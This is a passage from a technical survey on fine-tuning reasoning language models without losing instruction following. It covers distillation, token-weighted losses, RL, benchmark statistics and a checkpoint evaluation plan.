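Yu and colleagues describe how developers can replace a teacher's solutions with the model's own. The model first attempts each problem, and the developer adds its correct solutions to the training set. When the model fails, the developer gives it a reference answer, has it try to reconstruct a solution, and keeps the result if it is correct. The main drawback is having to generate and check these attempts. If the reconstructed solution is also wrong, the developer has to drop the problem or keep the teacher's text, so the method helps least with the hardest problems.

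In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared two training sets for fine-tuning Qwen3-32B to obey instructions about its chain of thought, such as reasoning in Chinese. One contained the model's own responses, with a few tokens corrected wherever it had broken the instruction, and the other contained complete responses by GPT-5. They then measured maths ability on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad-level problems.

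The model solved 61 per cent of these problems both before and after training on its own text, and 43 per cent after training on GPT-5's. However, its compliance with instructions rose from 13 per cent to only 40 per cent with its own text, compared with 92 per cent with GPT-5's. Training on its own text changed both abilities less, probably because the model would have written most of those tokens anyway.

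Fine-tuning a model on its own text can also weaken instruction following. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the model's own replies to chat prompts, and its IFEval score fell at any practical learning rate. The company's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) suggests that the score fell because each finite batch of replies shifts the model slightly, whereas the updates would cancel out if averaged over all the replies the model could write. After a shift, the fixed training replies no longer match what the model would write, and the mismatch grows.

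### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch, because the student keeps writing new text throughout training. The reward for each token *y_t* compares the teacher's probability with the student's own:

$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where π is the student. Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.5. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is ln(0.05/0.5), or −2.30, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the reward is +0.18. On average, maximising this reward minimises the KL divergence from the student to the teacher.

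In one example, a student model calculated the number of ice cubes in a hot frying pan without accounting for melting. The tokens that began the mistaken line of reasoning received the largest penalties. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it followed from the earlier reasoning. RL with a single reward for the whole answer could not penalize these tokens differently.

Thinking Machines Lab tested the method on maths by first fine-tuning Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 long solutions, after which it scored 60 per cent on the AIME. About 150 updates of on-policy distillation raised the score to 70 per cent. By extrapolation, SFT would have needed about 2 million solutions to reach the same score, and 9 to 30 times as much compute. The figure of 9 applies if the teacher's solutions already exist.

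In a separate experiment, Thinking Machines Lab tested whether the method could restore instruction following. The lab trained Qwen3-8B, which already followed instructions well, on internal company documents, and in some runs mixed in chat data that Qwen3-8B had generated. It then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on general chat prompts, so this step needed no stronger model.

| Training | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
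|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 85 |
| Documents only | 43 | 45 |
| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The same mixture, then on-policy distillation | 41 | 83 |

Distillation recovered four of the six points lost in the mixed run, and the model's knowledge of the documents also improved. But the chat data had already prevented most of the damage, and no run shows whether distillation alone could repair a drop to 45.

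The damage also came from training on company documents, not reasoning solutions, and the maths and IFEval results belong to different models. A direct test would be to fine-tune an instruct model on long maths solutions and then use its original version as the teacher. However, a teacher that answers directly might train the student to stop reasoning on chat prompts. Nemotron 3 Ultra, which had a specialist teacher for instruction following, is still the best evidence that on-policy distillation can improve both abilities together.

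### Weighting tokens by probability or entropy

Other methods keep the teacher's solutions but change the loss. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoFT*, give a general form that covers many of them. In the notation used so far, the loss for one example is

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \Big[ -w_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda_t\, \Omega_t(\pi, \pi_0) \Big]$$

The weight *w_t* sets how strongly the model learns token *t*. In the second term, Ω measures distance from the original model π₀, often as a KL divergence, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on that distance. In plain SFT, *w_t* = 1 for every token and λ = 0.

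*Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) lists the token weights used in several methods. Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) sets the weight to the probability that the model currently gives the supplied token. Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT) instead uses entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens. EAFT calculates entropy for the 20 most likely tokens and divides it by ln 20, so the weight runs from 0 when the model is certain to 1 when all 20 are equally likely.

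Suppose the model gives the supplied token a probability of 0.05 at two positions. At the first position, another token has the remaining 0.95. The entropy is −0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 = 0.199, and dividing by ln 20 gives a weight of 0.07. At the second position, 20 tokens have a probability of 0.05 each, so the weight is 1. The upward push on the supplied token's logit is the weight multiplied by the gap between the token's probability and 1, which is 0.95 at both positions. The push is therefore about 0.06 at the first position and 0.95 at the second.

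| Method | Push when the model is confident | Push when the model is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DFT | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| EAFT | 0.06 | 0.95 |

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (EAFT) that most forgetting comes from the first kind of token, where the model is confident and the training text disagrees. To test this, they excluded from the loss the tokens that ranked in the lowest 15 per cent for both entropy and probability. This almost eliminated forgetting on their tests, but the model also learned less of the new task. EAFT therefore reduces the influence of such tokens instead of removing them.

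They then fine-tuned three instruct models on 19,000 correct maths solutions written by a larger instruct model. Each cell shows the average score on three maths tests, followed by the IFEval score. TALR is another method that gives less weight to improbable tokens.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-32B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 / 81.0 | 43.8 / 78.3 | 34.5 / 74.4 |
| Plain SFT | 69.4 / 79.5 | 66.5 / 74.2 | 40.1 / 69.8 |
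| SFT with KL penalty | 69.0 / 74.9 | 53.6 / 68.1 | 36.7 / 66.4 |
| DFT | 63.5 / 77.0 | 55.3 / 70.0 | 36.4 / 69.7 |
| TALR | 64.4 / 78.1 | 59.5 / 72.5 | 40.0 / 71.3 |
| EAFT | 69.3 / 80.1 | 65.5 / 78.4 | 39.4 / 72.0 |

Of the training methods, EAFT gave the highest IFEval score on all three models, and it kept nearly all of plain SFT's gain in maths. For Qwen2.5-32B, it prevented the whole four-point loss in instruction following. Its advantage over plain SFT on Qwen3-4B was only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. DFT did worse than plain SFT at maths on every model and no better on IFEval, so EAFT's benefit probably comes from the choice of tokens and not just from smaller updates. EAFT also adds very little computation, because it uses probabilities the model has already calculated.

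It is less clear whether EAFT would work as well on long chains of thought. When a model first learns to reason at length, it may put nearly all its probability on ending the solution just where the training text continues with "Wait". EAFT would give that token a low weight, even though the token starts one of the habits the training is meant to teach. The final scores also don't rule out that the drop in instruction following under plain SFT was temporary.

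### KL penalties and softer targets

A KL penalty, a more obvious way to prevent forgetting, gave the lowest IFEval score for every model in these experiments. It also removed more than half of Qwen2.5-32B's gain in maths. This may be because such a penalty usually applies to the training text, so it keeps the model close to its original behaviour on maths solutions without directly protecting its behaviour on other prompts.

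The penalty looks much better on the average of three general tests that Diao and colleagues also report. For Qwen3-4B, it ranks second, behind EAFT, because a rise from 85.2 to 89.4 on a Chinese pronoun test partly offset a six-point drop on IFEval.

SoFT, a method from Jing and colleagues, combines token weights with a penalty by changing the training target. Plain SFT pushes the probability of every supplied token towards 1, whereas SoFT sets a minimum and otherwise changes the original model's probabilities as little as possible. Suppose the minimum is 0.7, and the original model gives the supplied token 0.1 and an alternative 0.6. The supplied token's target becomes 0.7 and the alternative's falls to 0.2, so the alternative remains the most likely of the unsupplied tokens. In the general loss, this is the same as giving the supplied token a weight of 2/3 and the original model's predictions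 a weight of 1/3. If the original model already gives the supplied token more than 0.7, the target is the original prediction.

The method needs the original model's probabilities for the training text, which developers can calculate once in advance. Jing and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 36,000 solutions, split equally among maths, programming, science and general questions, and counted a problem as solved if any of four attempts was right. Plain SFT lowered the score on one maths test from 52.0 to 42.3 per cent, while SoFT raised it to 55.3. They did not test the model on IFEval. The plain SFT run may also have been too short, since the model had trained on only 9,000 maths solutions and could still have been in the early dip.

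### Corrections after SFT

Token weights like those in DFT and EAFT are never negative, so they can weaken an update but not reverse it. In *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) therefore adjust the model after ordinary SFT. Their method, SCALE, freezes the original model weights and the changes SFT made to them, then trains small gates that multiply these changes by a factor for each token and each part of the network. A factor of 0 removes a change, a negative factor reverses it, and a factor above 1 amplifies it. Weight merging uses a single factor for the whole model.

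This stage trains the gates only to lower the entropy of the model's predictions, so it needs no reference answers. It improved average maths scores over DFT by 1.9 to 6.1 points in three models, and scores on general tests remained competitive. But Li, He and colleagues show that lowering the entropy makes errors worse when the model already favours a wrong token.

Another approach combines the fine-tuned model with the original, without changing either. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the fine-tuned model answers first, and the original model sees that answer before writing the final one. Across 19 pairs of models, this kept 92.0 per cent of the gains from fine-tuning and recovered 94.2 per cent of the lost general ability. However, it requires running two models for every request. Small original models also often returned just the boxed answer,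 which broke instructions to use particular words or sections.

### Rewarding compliance with RL

After a model has learned to reason, developers can also train it directly to follow instructions. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, did this with RL, without using a stronger model as a judge. They started from 3,000 requests and added up to five constraints to each, one at a time, so that the model could earn rewards on easy versions before attempting the full request.

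A program checks constraints such as JSON format. For constraints such as imitating an author's style, the researchers trained a small classifier on the model's own responses. They labelled a response as compliant if the prompt included the constraint, and as non-compliant if the model wrote it before the constraint was added. This labelling takes little effort but is approximate, because the model sometimes fails to follow a constraint in its prompt. The classifier scored a group of responses in 0.3 seconds, compared with 35.7 seconds for the reasoning model QwQ-32B, but QwQ-32B's scores agreed better with human rankings.

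The training data also included about 6,400 maths and science problems, with a reward for correct answers. The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. ComplexBench and Collie test models on constraints that differ from those in the training data.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (prompt level, loose) | 61.7 | 71.7 |
| ComplexBench | 55.2 | 60.7 |
| Collie | 25.2 | 27.0 |
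| AIME 2024 | 51.2 | 49.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 38.7 | 36.0 |
| GPQA | 49.1 | 50.0 |

Instruction following improved a good deal, and reasoning hardly changed. The small drops on the AIME could be due to chance, even with 30 attempts per question. The results do not show how much the maths and science problems helped protect reasoning. Instruction following improved less on unfamiliar constraints, and a newer 8-billion-parameter model gained 7.4 points on IFEval but only 0.2 on Collie.

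### Fine-tuning on compliant reasoning

RL of this kind rewards the final response. In their trial on the chain of thought, Kwon and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B generate reasoning, then altered it to meet the instruction. They used simple rules to remove commas or change the text to capitals, and GPT-4o to translate or shorten it. About 95 per cent of the altered texts met the instruction.

| Training examples | Compliance | Accuracy |
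|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 238 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 953 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

Training on 238 examples more than doubled compliance but lost about 12 correct answers out of 300. With four times as many examples, compliance rose further, but the total drop in accuracy reached nine points. The training takes little compute, since it is a single pass over fewer than 1,000 examples on one eight-GPU machine. Kwon and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to overfitting, because the training questions were unlike those in the test. The altered text may also contribute, since putting a chain of thought in capitals keeps the model's own content but makes nearly every token different from what the model would have written.

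### Correcting only the first violation

Yakovleva and colleagues change far less of the text. The model writes a response, and an editor, which is either a program or GPT-5, finds the first place where the reasoning breaks the instruction. The editor replaces as little as possible, on average fewer than two tokens, and the model continues from there. If the reasoning breaks the instruction again, the editor makes another correction, up to ten.

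In the general loss, corrected tokens have a weight of 1 and all others have 0. A KL penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour on the text it writes after each correction. In the offline version, all corrections come from the original model's responses. In the online version, the model keeps writing new responses as it trains, so the corrections address its current mistakes.

The researchers compared both versions with full-response SFT and with GRPO, which rewarded compliance. The first two rows of the table give the percentage of chains of thought that followed the instruction. One of the unfamiliar instructions is to compare two approaches before choosing one.

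| Test | Before | SFT, own edited text | SFT, GPT-5's text | GRPO | Offline edits | Online edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions seen in training | 13 | 40 | 92 | 64 | 87 | 97 |
| Unfamiliar instructions | 2 | 5 | 63 | 30 | 68 | 34 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 61 | 61 | 43 | 60 | 57 | 59 |

Both versions taught the familiar instructions with only a small drop in maths performance. The offline version used the same responses as SFT on the model's own text, so the difference between 87 and 40 per cent comes from the loss function. If a 5,000-token response contains three corrections of two tokens each, they make up only 0.12 per cent of the terms in the ordinary SFT loss. With GRPO, the score on the instruction to reason in JSON stayed at zero, because the original model never wrote its reasoning that way and so every attempt earned the same reward.

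Online training gave the best results on the six kinds of instruction it covered but carried over poorly to new ones. Yakovleva and colleagues suggest that it concentrated on the remaining violations of those six. The offline version generalised well only with the KL penalty. Without it, compliance with familiar instructions fell only from 87 to 85 per cent, but compliance with unfamiliar ones fell from 68 to 30 per cent. A penalty on text the model writes itself may therefore work better than one on a teacher's solutions. A typical run took about 10 hours on two machines with four accelerators each, not counting GPT-5's corrections.

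They also used the online version to train the model to draft an ordinary reply, check it against the user's constraint and revise it if necessary. With one constraint per prompt, accuracy rose from 85 to 96 per cent on the three kinds of IFEval constraint used in training, but fell from 93 to 91 per cent on the other kinds. The model flagged and revised only 18 per cent of the drafts that broke a constraint. Its revisions succeeded 62 per cent of the time.

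### Missing measurements and faulty baselines

Many studies of new training methods measure only one of the two abilities. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) reports that a refinement of on-policy distillation raised a model's score from 47.8 to 52.2 per cent, but all 90 test problems are competition maths. The score therefore doesn't show whether the model became worse at following instructions.

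Some studies are better designed. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) trains models on IFEval, general knowledge or Countdown, then tests each model on the tasks it was not trained on. Puerto and colleagues test their trained models on IFEval and MathIF, which use types of constraint absent from the training data, and also score the maths answers.

A new method can also look better than it is because the baseline is weak. Some methods combine SFT and RL in a single stage, for example by placing a teacher's solutions among the model's own attempts. Several papers reported that these methods beat the usual sequence of SFT followed by RL. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced much of this advantage to two bugs in widely used training software, which had weakened the baseline.

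The first bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. To save memory, training software often splits a batch into smaller parts and adds up their gradients before updating the weights. When the optimiser ran in the computer's main memory instead of on the GPU, DeepSpeed passed it only the gradients from the first part. If a batch was split into eight parts, seven-eighths of its data had no effect on the update.

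The second bug affected OpenRLHF and other training frameworks, which averaged the loss within each part and then averaged the results. Suppose one part has 100 response tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and another has 10,000 with an average of 0.5. The average over all tokens is 0.51, but the software would calculate 1.25 because each token in the first part would count 100 times as much as one in the second.

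Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. With bugs in both the loss and the optimiser, the model averaged 48.3 per cent on six tests. Fixing only the loss raised this to 49.1, fixing only the optimiser raised it to 53.4, and fixing both raised it to 54.0. A separate implementation without either bug reached 53.8, which is good evidence that the fixes were correct.

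After RL, the corrected model averaged 57.0 per cent on six maths tests, compared with 53.2 per cent for SRFT, the best published single-stage method. SRFT still scored higher on three tests outside maths, with 62.5 per cent to the corrected model's 59.9. SRFT's baseline had a different weakness, a learning rate one tenth of the usual one. When Limozin and colleagues reproduced that baseline, it scored 48.3 per cent, 5.5 points below SFT at the usual rate.

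Limozin and colleagues did not measure instruction following, so the corrected baselines could still have lost more of it than the methods those baselines beat. They also did not try a single-stage method after a properly trained SFT stage, where it might still help. The first bug dates from September 2024 and could have affected any SFT run that used DeepSpeed in the same way, including runs in studies of forgetting. Limozin and colleagues recommend checking results in independently written software.

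## How to track a training run

A checkpoint's average accuracy over single attempts can't show whether the model would have solved a problem on another try, how much of a change in accuracy is due to chance, or whether a failed answer was wrong or just unfinished. Other measurements can show these things, but each can mislead in its own way.

### One attempt and many attempts

Pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in *k* attempts, is hard to measure from only *k* answers, because each problem then gives just a noisy yes or no. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead sampled a larger number of answers, *n*, counted the correct ones, *c*, and averaged this estimate over the problems:

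$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Pass@*k* is one minus the share of possible groups of *k* answers that contain no correct one. Suppose a model writes ten answers and two are right. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and 56 of them contain neither correct answer, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. Pass@1 is 0.20.

Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut of putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k is biased. If the true success rate is 0.2, the true pass@5 is 0.67. The shortcut gives that value when a batch of ten answers contains two correct ones, but batches vary, and over many of them it averages only 0.59. The unbiased estimator averages 0.67.

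The formula also assumes that each answer is an independent draw from the model. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises studies that apply it to the test cases of a single program, as if each test case were a separate attempt.

The sampling temperature also matters, since a higher one gives more varied answers. For one small model, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8. The temperature has to stay the same throughout a run, or a change in the setting will look like a change in the model.

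Pass@1 and pass@k can rank two models in opposite orders. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an invented example with three problems. Model A solves them with probabilities of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and model B with probabilities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25.

| Attempts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.4 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 67.0 | 66.5 |
| 100 | 69.8 | 99.8 |

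Model A is far better for someone who asks once, but Model B is better if software can check a hundred of its answers and keep a correct one.

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues saw two measures of accuracy move in opposite directions within one training run. Over 100 epochs on GSM8K, their model's single-attempt accuracy rose almost steadily, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts peaked within the first few epochs and then fell sharply. They attributed the drop to overconfidence, which made the 100 answers too alike. Because they needed varied answers for a second model to choose from, they trained the model that generated them for only two epochs.

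### How much of a change is luck

If a model has a probability *p* of solving each of *n* problems and tries each one once, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error on 30 AIME problems is about 9 percentage points for a model with 50% accuracy. Two equally good checkpoints would differ by 13 points or more about a third of the time. IFEval has 541 prompts, so its standard error is about 2 points.

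Making 16 attempts at each AIME problem lowers the error to 2.3 points by averaging out some of the randomness in the model's answers. The 30 problems may still be a poor sample of all the problems someone could ask, and more attempts can't fix that. The choice of problems matters less when comparing checkpoints, since they are all tested on the same ones.

Comparing results prompt by prompt can detect smaller changes than comparing averages. Suppose that between two checkpoints a model starts failing 30 IFEval prompts it used to pass and starts passing 14 it used to fail. Its score drops by 16 of 541 prompts, or 3.0 points. If the two scores came from separate sets of prompts, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.9 points, and the drop could easily be chance. With the same prompts at both checkpoints, the standard error is √(30 + 14)/541, or 1.2 points, so the drop is probably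 real.

The more checkpoints a team tests, the more the best score overstates the model's ability. If eight checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 9 points, the highest score will on average be about 13 points too high. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of problems and scoring it on another avoids this bias.

### Wrong, unfinished and unreadable answers

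Two checkpoints with the same accuracy can need quite different remedies. These invented results are for 500 maths answers from each.

| Outcome | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 350 | 350 |
| Finished but wrong | 130 | 40 |
| Finished, but the program found no answer | 10 | 60 |
| Reached the token limit | 10 | 50 |

Checkpoints A and B both score 70 per cent. A's errors are mostly in the maths, while B mostly fails to finish or to put its answer where the checking program looks for it. More training may well fix B's problem, as it did in several of the runs on long solutions.

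Signs of such failures often appear in real scores. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 13.1 per cent on GPQA after SFT. That is about half the score expected from guessing, so if the model's usable answers were no better than guesses, only about half of its responses contained one.

Recording the outcomes takes almost no extra work, because the software already detects whether a response ended by itself or reached the limit. Someone still has to read a sample of the responses in which the program found no answer, since the fault may lie in the program. The team can also let a sample of cut-off answers continue and count how many turn out right, rather than rely on accuracy among finished answers, which favours easy problems.

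The same split is useful on IFEval, where a response that never gets as far as a reply also counts as a failure.

### Problems solved and then lost

A model can also solve a problem at one checkpoint and fail it at the end of the run. Li, Xu and colleagues call this temporal forgetting. They trained three Qwen2.5 models on maths, using SFT and RL in separate runs, and saved eight checkpoints per run. At each checkpoint, the model answered each question once, always choosing the most probable next token. The table shows the SFT run for the 7-billion-parameter model. OlympiadBench is a set of olympiad problems.

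| Test | Correct at the end | Correct at some checkpoint | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 69.8 | 86.6 | 16.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 40.1 | 55.8 | 15.7 |
| GPQA | 25.3 | 81.4 | 56.1 |

Across all the paper's runs on these tests, the difference ranged from 6.4 to 56.1 per cent. By the paper's definition, these figures are shares of all questions, although its abstract describes them as shares of the final errors. On MATH-500, the 16.8 per cent amounts to more than half of the model's final errors.

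The GPQA figure is much less impressive than it looks, because random guessing alone can produce a high forgetting score. A model that guessed at all eight checkpoints would answer 90 per cent of the questions correctly at least once, but only 25 per cent at the last checkpoint. The remaining 65 per cent would count as forgotten.

Unstable answers might explain the result on MATH-500, though guessing can't. Suppose small changes in the weights can switch the model's answer to a problem between right and wrong, and each is equally likely at any checkpoint. The model will almost certainly get that problem right at least once in eight checkpoints, and it has a 50 per cent chance of getting it wrong at the last, which would look like forgetting. Testing more checkpoints also increases apparent forgetting, because the model has more chances to be right at least once.

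Sampling each problem several times at each checkpoint can separate a real loss of ability from random variation in the model's answers. If a model solves a problem in 12 of 16 attempts at one checkpoint and 3 of 16 at the next, it has almost certainly got worse at that problem. A drop from 9 to 6 could easily be chance.

A second experiment by Li, Xu and colleagues provides better evidence that checkpoints really differ. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with RL and drew 64 answers per problem, either all from the final checkpoint or spread evenly over eight checkpoints. Spreading them raised pass@64 by more than 19 points on AIME 2024, 13 on AMC (an easier contest) and 4 on AIME 2025. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the AIME gains amount to about six problems in 2024 and one in 2025. They tested only an RL run, so it's unclear how much SFT checkpoints would gain.

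A lost ability may also be quick to recover, as Sheikh's retraining experiments showed. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) measures recovery time in a small network that first learned an artificial grammar and then lost some of its rules through fine-tuning. At each checkpoint, the researchers retrained a copy on the original grammar and counted the steps until the missing rules returned. Recovery took more steps after longer fine-tuning. For a while, the network relearned several kinds of rule much faster than a new network could learn them, but this advantage disappeared late in fine-tuning. If language models behave similarly, a team that notices a loss should try to repair it early.

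### Choosing a checkpoint for RL

A checkpoint that scores well after SFT isn't always the best one to train further with RL. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Feiyang Kang and colleagues (2025) ran SFT on many versions of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct, then gave each version the same RL. Training on the shortest solutions raised scores fastest during SFT but led to worse models after RL than training on a random selection. Training for eight epochs instead of two on the same data could have the same effect.

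They then looked for measurements that predict the score after RL, such as validation loss and pass@64. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means that ranking the models by the measurement gives exactly the same order as ranking them by their scores after RL. In the "same source" columns, the models differed in how many examples they saw and how often. In the "different selections" columns, they trained on different choices of solutions, such as the shortest or longest.

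| Measured after SFT | Llama, same source | Mistral, same source | Llama, different selections | Mistral, different selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-attempt accuracy | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Validation loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Pass@64 probably works because this kind of RL can only strengthen answers that the model already produces sometimes. Validation loss rose when a model trained on the same data too many times, and models with a high loss gained less from RL. Validation loss has no entry in the last two columns because the typical loss differs between selections of solutions, so the values can't be compared fairly.

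This seems to contradict Cobbe and colleagues and Kopiczko and colleagues, who found that reasoning scores improved while validation loss got worse. But they scored their models right after SFT, whereas Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues were predicting results after RL. A rising validation loss may therefore be harmless if training ends with SFT but a bad sign if RL comes next. In their survey, Yu and colleagues describe several SFT methods that keep alternative tokens probable for this reason.

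Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues recommend choosing among SFT models by discarding those with both a lower score and a higher validation loss than the others, then ranking the rest by pass@64. Predicting the actual score after RL is harder and requires a few trial runs to calibrate the estimate.

The evidence covers only maths and one RL method, GRPO. The advice is also useful only if the choice of checkpoint affects the result after RL, and in the same study, versions of Qwen3-4B-Base with very different SFT scores finished RL at nearly the same level. Measuring pass@64 also takes a lot of compute. The researchers sampled 256 answers per problem, which for 500 problems at 5,300 tokens per answer would take about 680 million tokens per checkpoint.

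### Measurements inside the model

Other researchers look at a model's internal activity for signs that its reasoning has changed. Such a measurement is more convincing if researchers have altered the activity it measures and the model's behaviour changed as they predicted.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* (Muhamed, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses crosscoders and Fisher information. A crosscoder is a small network that learns one list of features to describe the activity of two models. Here, the two are a model before and after SFT, and some features appear in both while others appear in only one. Fisher information measures how much a small change in a parameter shifts a model's predictions (*Where to Adapt Matters*, 2026). For example, if a model is choosing between two answers and the parameter is the difference between their logits, the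 Fisher information is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of one of the answers. This is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99 per cent sure, so the same small change shifts the undecided model's predictions about 25 times as much, as measured by KL divergence.

The crosscoder comparison suggested that SFT reuses some of the base model's features and suppresses others. Muhamed and colleagues tested this by blocking gradients during training. Blocking the shared features stopped the model from learning to reason, but blocking the base-only features did not. This is good evidence that reasoning doesn't depend on the suppression, though preventing it might not be enough to preserve the model's other abilities.

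*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models* supports the idea of reuse with a different intervention. It identified a direction in the activations of the base model Llama-3.1-8B and showed that pushing the R1-distilled version's activations along this direction made it backtrack. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared parameters instead in *Differential Fine-Tuning Large Language Models Towards Better Diverse Reasoning Abilities*. Some parameters mainly helped one kind of reasoning and others were shared by several kinds, and updating the two groups differently reduced conflicts between tasks.

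Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, looked for stages in a chain of thought. They recorded the language model's activity at the end of each sentence, compressed it, and fitted a statistical model with a few hidden states. Each state has its own rule for predicting the next sentence's activity from the current one, and the statistical model also includes the probability of moving from any state to any other. One of their measures is the effective number of states, which is 4 when four states are used equally but only 1.2 when one state accounts for 97 per cent of the sentences and the other three for 1 per cent each.

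When Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on 100,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, the effective number of these states rose in the first quarter of training, from two to nine on MATH-500 and from five to six on GSM8K. The transitions between states were most distinct around the middle of the run. The chance of staying in the same state fell during this run, but in most of the finished reasoning models it was higher than in their base models, so it is a doubtful signal for deciding when to stop training.

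To test whether the states affect reasoning, Harrasse and colleagues nudged base models' activity every 20 tokens toward transitions typical of their reasoning versions. They used problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With the nudges, the models solved 22 to 60 per cent of these problems in eight new attempts, depending on the model and test. But they would have solved some of them in eight new attempts without nudges. A model that solves a problem 10 per cent of the time has a 43 per cent chance of failing eight times in a row, then a 57 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in the next eight. The comparison needs new attempts without nudges, and preferably some with random nudges of the same size.

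Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measure how much a model's activity moves from one token to the next. For each token after the first, they calculate

$$m(t) = \sum_{l} w_l(t)\, \lVert h_l(t) - h_l(t-1) \rVert$$

Here *h* is the activity at token *t* and layer *l*, and *m* is a weighted sum, across layers, of how far the activity has moved since the previous token. StALT is the average of *m* over the response. The weights *w* add up to one at each token and are larger for layers that change the activity more. For example, if a model has two layers with weights 0.12 and 0.88, and the activity has moved by 2 and 5, then *m* for that token is 0.12 × 2 + 0.88 × 5, or about 4.6.

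Correct answers from reasoning models tend to have a higher StALT than wrong ones. But when Furuya and Tanimura fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, its StALT fell steadily while its accuracy rose slightly. They suggest that the model was relying more on memorised patterns. That's plausible because they tested it on the problems it had trained on, but the test can't show what happened to its reasoning on new problems. They also found that StALT changed when they varied how much reasoning a task required, but they didn't change the activity StALT measures to see whether accuracy would change too.

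Answer length is easier to compute than StALT and, for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, distinguishes right from wrong answers about as well. Given one right and one wrong answer, the right one has the higher StALT 69 per cent of the time and is shorter 71 per cent of the time. StALT still helps somewhat to tell right from wrong among answers of similar length. For now, internal measurements are more useful for research into how fine-tuning works than for deciding when to stop training.

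### A plan for eight epochs

Suppose a team plans to fine-tune a 14-billion-parameter base model on long maths solutions for 640 updates (80 per epoch). The main Qwen3-14B run by Ren and colleagues matches this setup, so the team can check its plan against the scores from that run.

Before training, the team tests the starting model twice with identical settings to see how much the results vary between tests. It then saves checkpoints at updates 10, 20, 30, 40, 80, 160, 320, 480 and 640. The early checkpoints are close together because the dip can come and go within the first epoch. If the learning rate rises more slowly than in the earlier run, the team should add a checkpoint at update 60, because the dip will probably come later.

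At the first four checkpoints, one attempt at each of 100 MATH-500 problems and 150 IFEval prompts is enough to detect a change as large as the 29-point IFEval dip in the earlier run, because the standard error is at most 5 points. From update 80 onward, the team runs the full set below. The last column gives the largest standard error, in percentage points, that random variation in the model's answers could cause.

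| Test | Problems × attempts | Responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 × 4 | 2,000 | 1.1 |
| AIME, two years | 60 × 16 | 960 | 1.6 |
| GPQA | 198 × 4 | 792 | 1.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, recent problems | 150 × 4 | 600 | 2.0 |
| IFEval | 541 × 2 | 1,082 | 1.5 |
| MathIF | 420 × 2 | 840 | 1.7 |

The full set has 6,274 responses. At 6,000 tokens each, generating them takes about 38 million tokens per checkpoint. In the middle of the dip, at 22,700 tokens each, it would take 142 million, and most of the responses measured would be unfinished.

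At every checkpoint, the team also records response length, the share of responses that finish, the share with no readable answer, token accuracy on the training data and validation loss. It tests the model on a set of harmful requests at the start, at update 320 and at the end, because refusals can weaken while every score in the table improves.

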